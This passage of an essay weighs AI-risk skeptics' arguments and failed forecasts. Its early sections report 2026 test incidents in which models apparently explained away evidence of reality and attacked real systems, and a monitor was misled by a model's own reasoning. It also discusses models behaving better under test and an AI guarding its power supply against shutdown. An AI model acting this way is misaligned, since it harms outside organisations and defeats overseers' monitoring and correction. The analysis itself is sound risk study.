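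But Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation, which had been close to LeCun's. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that they were not in a simulation, and had pursued the task recklessly.

The best evidence comes from the most serious incident. Researchers restarted the model from different points and edited what it had seen. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it didn't meaningfully change what it did unless the signs were unambiguous, in which case it stopped. In another incident, a model stopped when it realized that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

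LeCun's description is therefore only partly right. The models were trying to complete the exercise, but nobody had asked them to attack real organizations. A contractor hired to test the locks on an empty building shouldn't break into the occupied one next door, even if the client forgot to put up a fence. Anthropic has an interest in how people see these incidents, so it helps that METR has agreed to investigate them independently.

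The models may not have wanted power, but this evidence shows that an AI can do harm without wanting it, which makes LeCun's point about orangutans much less reassuring.

### Can good AI police bad AI?

LeCun told Fridman that the answer to a rogue AI would be "my smart AI police", which he compared to a spam filter. He said that an AI built by a hostile government to manipulate voters would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart. He also expected no one to get far ahead, because new methods spread quickly between companies. Ng relied on a similar defense when he gave less than a 1% chance that other AI systems would fail to expose or stop a rogue one.

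Anthropic tested a small version of this idea by checking whether its AI monitors would have flagged the incidents. One monitor, which reviews a model's actions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious case. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Newer monitors, which can stop a run in progress, reliably caught the behavior.

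AI can help to police AI, but monitors that are about as capable as the systems they check won't necessarily stop them. A monitor may wrongly accept a bad argument. Ng's 1% figure would be reasonable only if a rogue system had to get past many monitors that don't share the same weakness, and monitors built on similar models might well share it.

### The comparison with jet engines

LeCun extended his turbojet comparison when he spoke to Fridman. He said engineers refined jet engines for decades without ever discovering a general theory of their safety, and didn't need a separate safety group because a better engine is also a safer one. He expects some AI guardrails to fail and engineers to correct them, and thinks it is ridiculous to suppose that a slight mistake would kill everyone.

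Some of Anthropic's results look like the process he describes. In a simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company also found that training on a wider range of exercises about respecting limits reduced models' tendency to explain away evidence.

But with Anthropic's Mythos 5, the better product was probably not the safer one. Anthropic trained one version partly on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, rewarding it only for accepting failure, and a second version without those tasks. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on safety tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably made the model less safe.

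The analogy has two other weak points. Jet engines improved over decades, whereas the length of software tasks that AI can complete has recently been growing about tenfold a year. A faulty engine also runs no better during an inspection, but Anthropic warns that more capable models may recognize tests and behave better during them, which would make their faults harder to find by trial and error.

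### What the guardrails would have to do

Critics in AI safety object, more basically, that LeCun assumes what he needs to show. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed an AI with a built-in component that gives every situation a discomfort score. The AI would predict the results of its possible actions and choose the ones that keep the score low over time. Engineers would fix this component permanently, so that learning couldn't change it. LeCun suggested the score could include something like pain, hunger and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company and praise, and discomfort at human pain.

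The critics argue that nobody knows how to write the parts of that score that reward kindness. If engineers trained a program to recognize happy, grateful people in video, and gave the AI a better score when the program saw them, an AI that kept people permanently drugged and thankful might score extremely well. Because the AI searches for whatever scores best, it will tend to find the cases where the score is wrong.

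The selfish parts of LeCun's design also create risk. An AI that feels something like hunger when its battery runs low has a reason to secure its power supply against anyone who might cut it off. The design would therefore give AI something similar to a survival instinct, which fits badly with LeCun's 2019 argument that AI was safe because it had never acquired one.

Defenders have several possible replies:

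- **Leave out hunger and pain.** This would help a little, but the coffee robot had neither, and curiosity may be necessary for learning.
- **People have selfish drives and still make good colleagues.** They do, but most people also have kindness and a sense of fairness, and no one knows how to turn those into code.
- **Score the AI's own description of a scene instead of the raw video.** Misleading images might then fool it less easily. However, people would have to understand those descriptions well enough to label them, and the descriptions could change as the AI learns.
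- **Add a separate component that looks for plans with unusually selfish motives.** This might catch some bad plans, but it could fail as well, or the AI might find a way to tamper with it.
- **The paper was an early sketch.** That is true, and every other part of the design was sketchy too. It would be a good defense if LeCun were only saying that the problem looked solvable.

The critics have shown that LeCun has not yet given a reason to believe an AI built this way would be safe, which is a serious gap in an argument that concludes there is no cause for concern. They haven't shown that such an AI would be dangerous. The disagreement depends mainly on whether engineers could notice and correct a bad guardrail before the AI did something irreversible. LeCun thinks they could because progress will be gradual. Someone who expects fast progress, or an AI that behaves well only while people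 are watching, has much less reason to agree.

### Chollet and the intelligence explosion

Chollet's 2017 essay concerns only one route to disaster, runaway self-improvement. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes part of his summary. The whole argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence depends on its situation. A brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture.
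2. People's surroundings, not their brains, are what currently limit their intelligence.
3. Most human intelligence is stored outside brains, in tools, books and institutions. This larger system already improves itself.
4. Systems that improve themselves run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Science is the closest example, and it advances at a roughly steady pace despite all its new tools.
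5. An AI that improves itself will therefore not explode.

Chollet's essay drew quick objections. MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) nine days later. Aaronson was annoyed that Chollet had relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats brute-force search when averaged over random problems. Real problems aren't random, so the theorem isn't useful for determining the limits of AI. Chollet had also argued that extremely intelligent people don't have equally extreme achievements, and Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

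Another difficulty is that brains matter as well as surroundings. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same environment as a child, but it doesn't learn to speak in sentences.

The failed predictions barely affect this argument, but AI's record since 2017 suggests where the argument is strongest. Robots still struggle in unfamiliar homes, whereas AI has advanced much faster in mathematics, where it needs little from the outside world except computing power. AI research is in between, because new ideas take only thought but testing them takes expensive experiments.

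His forecast of steady progress is harder to judge. Mind Matters (2018) summarized it as a linear pace, like that of other sciences. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but a different measure could easily show a straight line. Developers have also been spending far more each year, so the trend doesn't show what AI could do by improving itself with fixed resources. A fairer test would be whether AI research speeds up sharply once AI does most of the work, without a matching increase in computing power.

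Even if Chollet is completely right, he has ruled out only an intelligence explosion. In Tegmark's scenario, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI until people have lost control, and this could happen at a steady pace.

### AI as a normal technology

The risk argument that depends least on the failed predictions comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do it. Their main premises are:

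1. Inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps, and each takes time.
2. Organizations are slow to adopt a powerful technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous.
3. People can control AI with ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes. They don't need to be smarter than the AI.
4. Society will therefore have time to deal with harms as they appear.

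Narayanan and Kapoor did make some predictions about ability. For instance, they doubted that AI would get much better than trained people at forecasting political events. But their argument would still hold if that prediction failed, because even a very capable AI can be adopted slowly. An AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still take years to change how hospitals work. Driverless taxis, for example, are still spreading city by city.

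The 2026 incidents fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. Slow adoption provided no protection, because the models did the damage during Anthropic's pre-release tests. An AI company can give its newest model a lot of freedom long before any hospital buys it. But disconnecting a test from the internet is the kind of ordinary control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and Anthropic thinks it would have worked.

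The remaining question is whether AI companies will use ordinary controls. Such controls kept aircraft safe partly because regulators forced airlines to use them and investigated every serious crash. Even if the skeptics are right that the risk is preventable, they could be wrong to expect that people will prevent it if AI companies in a hurry keep failing at basic precautions.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who also treats AI mainly as an economic and social phenomenon, was unmoved by the incidents. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and described many of the young people who worry about it as naive and inexperienced in engineering. LeCun accused many people in AI safety of having an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes AI risk very seriously. They may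 be right about some of these people. But LeCun also has an agenda, since he heads a company that is betting against LLMs, and we can't tell from either side's motives whether a guardrail will work.

### Events that were supposed to be the warning

A skeptic can also defend inaction by saying that clear warning signs will come before anything terrible happens. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled that many computer scientists took this view twenty years ago. They thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They expected that people would first see AI agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and see AI solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. They thought the time to panic would be when those things happened.

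Aaronson wrote this in September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack and a week after news that mathematicians and AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. (The solution covers fluids under an outside force, and the case without one is still open.) He thinks the signs have now appeared, and he is tired of what he calls a "shell game", in which people deny ever doubting the latest achievement and name a new one that would really worry them.

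His complaint is fair against anyone who named those events in advance. But he was recalling a general attitude rather than quoting LeCun or Ng, so he hasn't shown that either of them abandoned a commitment. The agents his colleagues imagined also had strange goals, whereas Anthropic found that its models were only trying to finish an exercise.

LeCun and Aaronson's old colleagues both expected trouble to build up in public instead of arriving overnight, and so far it has, which slightly supports LeCun's position. But the advantage of gradual progress is that people can respond to early failures, so someone who relies on that advantage can't also treat each early failure as irrelevant. LeCun could make his position easier to test by saying now what would worry him, such as an agent that escaped from a well-built sandbox or hid its actions from the people running the test.

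### Doubting LLMs and worrying anyway

Someone can expect little of LLMs and still worry about AI's risks, as Marcus does. He has been at least as critical of LLMs as LeCun has been, yet he wants AI regulated. In March 2023 he wrote that there was plenty to worry about whether or not superintelligence was close.

LeCun expects that, because of their weaknesses, LLMs will be replaced by something else before AI becomes powerful enough to threaten anyone. Marcus considers those weaknesses dangerous because companies are already giving unreliable systems access to important things. Both can accept the same list of errors and hallucinations, but they disagree about whether people will wait for AI to be reliable before depending on it.

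The failed predictions weaken some of Marcus's worries and strengthen others. If LLMs make fewer mistakes, some of the harms he fears become less likely, but companies will also trust the models with more. He worries mostly about disasters short of extinction, and the 2026 incidents fit that worry quite well. The models that broke into real systems had misjudged where they were, and they were capable enough for the mistake to matter.

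## Other forecasters' records, and how far a poor record should lower trust

People who expected more from AI than skeptics did, or who fear it, have also put dates on their predictions, and events have often moved more slowly than they predicted.

### Musk, Hinton and Amodei

Musk both promotes AI and fears it. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, as Morris (2024) notes in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. That forecast, which Marcus offered to bet against, failed. HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024) also quotes him as saying "within two years", but the forecast fails with a deadline of April 2026 too, since that spring the best models scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, all of which members of the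 public had completed. Musk had previously expected AGI in 2029, a date that has not yet passed.

Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists combined a prediction about deep learning with advice to stop training them. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, thinks the prediction was within Hinton's expertise but the advice depended on many things outside it.

Hinton said the prediction would come true within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years", according to The New Republic. It clearly failed by the five-year date. Gans reports that by 2025 most radiology models still looked for a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. The ten-year date has now passed too, and on that date the prediction is "narrowed" at best, because software does well on some findings but not on scans in general.

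The advice turned out much worse. The number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also made imaging cheaper and faster, which increases demand for it.

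Hinton later said he had been speaking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he thinks he had the direction right but overestimated the speed. That is a fair defense of the prediction, but not of the advice, which was about people's careers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Six months later The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded in October 2025 that the forecast hadn't come true even at Anthropic.

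Amodei's prediction came much closer to being true at Anthropic over the following months. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said he hadn't written any code for more than two months (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). In May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to company figures reported by VibeCodeHQ. So even if the prediction covered only Anthropic, which is the reading most favorable to Amodei, he was at least several months too early.

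The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI helps. Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code that isn't worth much.

### Dated forecasts by people worried about extinction

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, two years of the scenario's events would take 2.2 to 2.9 years.

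*AI 2027* predicted slightly faster progress overall than has occurred, but it underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. The most alarming events in the scenario come later, so its accuracy so far is weak evidence about whether they will happen.

In 2021, Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more. Paul Christiano, a researcher who also worries about AI takeover, put it at about 8%. AI Forecast Ledger counts Yudkowsky's forecast as a hit because he took the side that AI would win. But both men expected slower progress than there was, though Yudkowsky's forecast was closer.

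| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Failed | Too fast |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists in 5 years, perhaps 10 | Failed at 5 years, narrowed at best at 10 | Too fast |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Failed | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Month-by-month scenario | 70% to 90% of the forecast pace | Slightly too fast, but too slow on revenue |
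| Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021 | Olympiad gold by 2025 is unlikely | It happened | Too slow |

Hinton and Amodei were too optimistic about how soon AI would do the work of a whole profession, while Yudkowsky and Christiano underestimated its progress on a test with clear right answers. The skeptics' record is similar, since their predictions were poor for mathematics but good for robots and agents.

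### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts are easier to compare in a tournament, where everyone answers the same questions, than when people choose their own. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts in one of those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts.

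The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' estimates did not converge over months of debate.

Three years later the organizers checked the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers and published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

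| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who worried less about extinction, were less accurate than the experts. Someone who looked only at this table might decide to trust the experts about risk as well.

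But the experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were again further off. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule of predicting no change, though both did far better than a sample of educated people from the public.

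The organizers then checked whether the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts correlated with their estimates of existential risk. They found no significant correlation, and concluded that short-term accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose view of long-term risk to believe.

This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that a poor record should lower trust in someone's view of risk only slightly. It isn't conclusive, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and being wrong about the price of hydrogen shouldn't affect anyone's credibility on AI takeover. Forecasts about AI could be more informative. The superforecasters themselves thought AI's progress affected the risk, since they more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk when asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

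### Skeptics and worriers argue for eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the same institute tried to find out why well-informed people disagreed so much. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the project found them through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

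They spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts, and the typical skeptic put in 80 hours. By the end each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly converged:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that the changes they did make had nothing to do with the project's arguments.

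They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. They expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. That figure is an average over the possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still change people's estimates a lot.

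Progress in many AI abilities turned out to be a poor crux. That makes sense, because the skeptics also expected AI to become highly capable in the long run. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups differed mainly over what would happen after that. The skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

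A skeptic of this kind could lose every bet about LLMs and change their mind very little. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities, such as an AI copying itself or avoiding shutdown. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of these abilities would persuade them more than theory would. The break-ins of 2026 don't clearly count as such demonstrations, because Anthropic found that its models were only trying to finish an exercise.

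The two groups also agreed more about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many skeptics considered even their small estimates for this century worryingly high.

Readers disagreed about what to conclude. One commented that an argument that can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not a good one, since long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another had already argued that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples. The first comment has some merit, but in 2022 superforecasters, despite their good records, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold. Assuming that the world changes slowly usually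 works well, but it failed them when AI won gold in July 2025.

### Newer panels

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its members have also underestimated AI on several questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. About a year later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

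In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Todd, a panel member who had expected faster progress than most of the others, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

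Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most, that AI experts had done somewhat better, and that only the leaders of AI companies had generally been too optimistic. He thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever those leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Todd has a stake in this, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also reports his own misses and notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now.

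Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points.

The superforecasters have at least responded to their mistakes. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will change society by 2040, their average rating rose by 0.39 in nine months, about twice as much as the experts'. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

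In May and June 2026, LEAP also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates under two assumptions about AI by 2030. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The estimates without either assumption come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

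| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These experts evidently think capability matters a lot, since they put the risk by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid. But even then they consider a catastrophe on this scale unlikely.

The institute has started asking AI models as well. In September 2026, the median estimate from four leading models was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July. But short-term accuracy didn't predict people's views on existential risk, so the benchmark result is a weak reason to prefer the models' estimates.

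### How much to discount an expert

A poor record is evidence about a person's judgment. It should lower trust most when the same reasoning led to both the failed forecast and the view of risk. Mitchell, for example, doubted that people would hand their decisions to machines partly because she didn't expect AI to become autonomous enough soon. If it does, she loses that reason. Only one premise of LeCun's argument, by contrast, depends directly on the limits of LLMs.

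The same test applies to the other side. Hinton predicted what would happen to a profession from what software could do with an image. Amodei reasoned similarly when he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, so his failed forecast about code should lower trust in that warning. That forecast has much less bearing on whether people could control an AI smarter than themselves.

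Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows the effect of discounting an expert's opinion. Suppose a reader puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert then says there is nothing to worry about. The reader thinks the expert would be five times as likely to say so if no catastrophe were coming as if one were. This factor of five, called the likelihood ratio, changes the odds to 1 to 45, or a probability of about 2.2%.

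Suppose several of the expert's predictions fail, and the reader cuts the ratio to 1.5. The odds become 1 to 13.5, a probability of 6.9%. All these figures are invented.

| How the reader treats the reassurance | Likelihood ratio | Odds of catastrophe | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it | 5 | 1 to 45 | 2.2% |
| Discounts it | 1.5 | 1 to 13.5 | 6.9% |
| Ignores it | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Treats it as a sign of danger | 0.5 | 1 to 4.5 | 18.2% |

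Trusting the expert less moves the reader's estimate back towards 10%, but never past it. To go above 10%, the reader would have to think the expert was more likely to be reassuring when a catastrophe was coming than when one wasn't, and a poor forecasting record alone doesn't show that.

The same calculation applies to warnings. A trusted expert's warning with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a 10% estimate to 35.7%, while a discounted warning with a ratio of 1.5 raises it to only 14.3%. Anyone who trusts LeCun less because his predictions failed should also trust Musk less for the same reason.

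The failed predictions can also raise the estimate directly, rather than through lower trust in the expert, because they show that AI is more capable than many people expected. A reader whose 10% already accounts for what AI can do in 2026 shouldn't count this evidence again.

### How few failures are enough?

A few failed predictions may not justify cutting the ratio from 5 to 1.5. Suppose a sound judge would be reassuring 90% of the time if no catastrophe were coming and 18% of the time if one were, while a careless judge would be reassuring 90% of the time either way. Cutting the ratio then means going from being certain that the expert is sound to thinking there is only about a 42% chance of it.

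Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a skeptic is a sound judge, and that sound judges get 30% of their bold predictions wrong while careless ones get 60% wrong. One failed prediction would lower the reader's confidence in the skeptic to 67% and raise the reader's estimate of the risk from 3.8% to 4.9%. Three independent failures would lower that confidence to 33% and raise the risk estimate to 7.5%.

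However, LeCun's claims about the object on the table, multiplying errors and inventing solutions all reflect one low opinion of LLMs, so they should count for less than three independent mistakes. The tournament's four AI results were also related, because they all depended on language models improving quickly. If they were independent, multiplying the experts' advantage on each would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The evidence is probably closer to that from a single question, which favors the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

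People also remember blunders better than successes. AI Forecast Ledger tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", and four of the five it had settled by September 2026 had failed, including Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Such a list is a poor basis for estimating how often these people are right. Hinton and LeCun worked on neural networks for decades, including years when most of their field had lost interest, and they were right about something far more important than radiologists or tables. A fair record would count that heavily in their favor.

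Overconfidence is a separate fault. Musk called his forecast a guess, whereas Hinton said his was "completely obvious", and LeCun was just as sure about the object on the table. The Brier score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Overconfidence is a habit of claiming more than the evidence supports, so it can also carry over to subjects where the reasoning is different. LeCun's record is therefore a better reason to doubt that the existential threat is "preposterously ridiculous" than to doubt that it is fairly unlikely.

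Extreme probabilities deserve suspicion even when the forecaster has a good record. Checking the accuracy of Ng's estimates of one in 10 million would take tens of millions of similar forecasts. The same caution applies to people who are almost certain that AI will kill everyone, since no record of short-term forecasts, however good, could justify that much confidence about something that has never happened.
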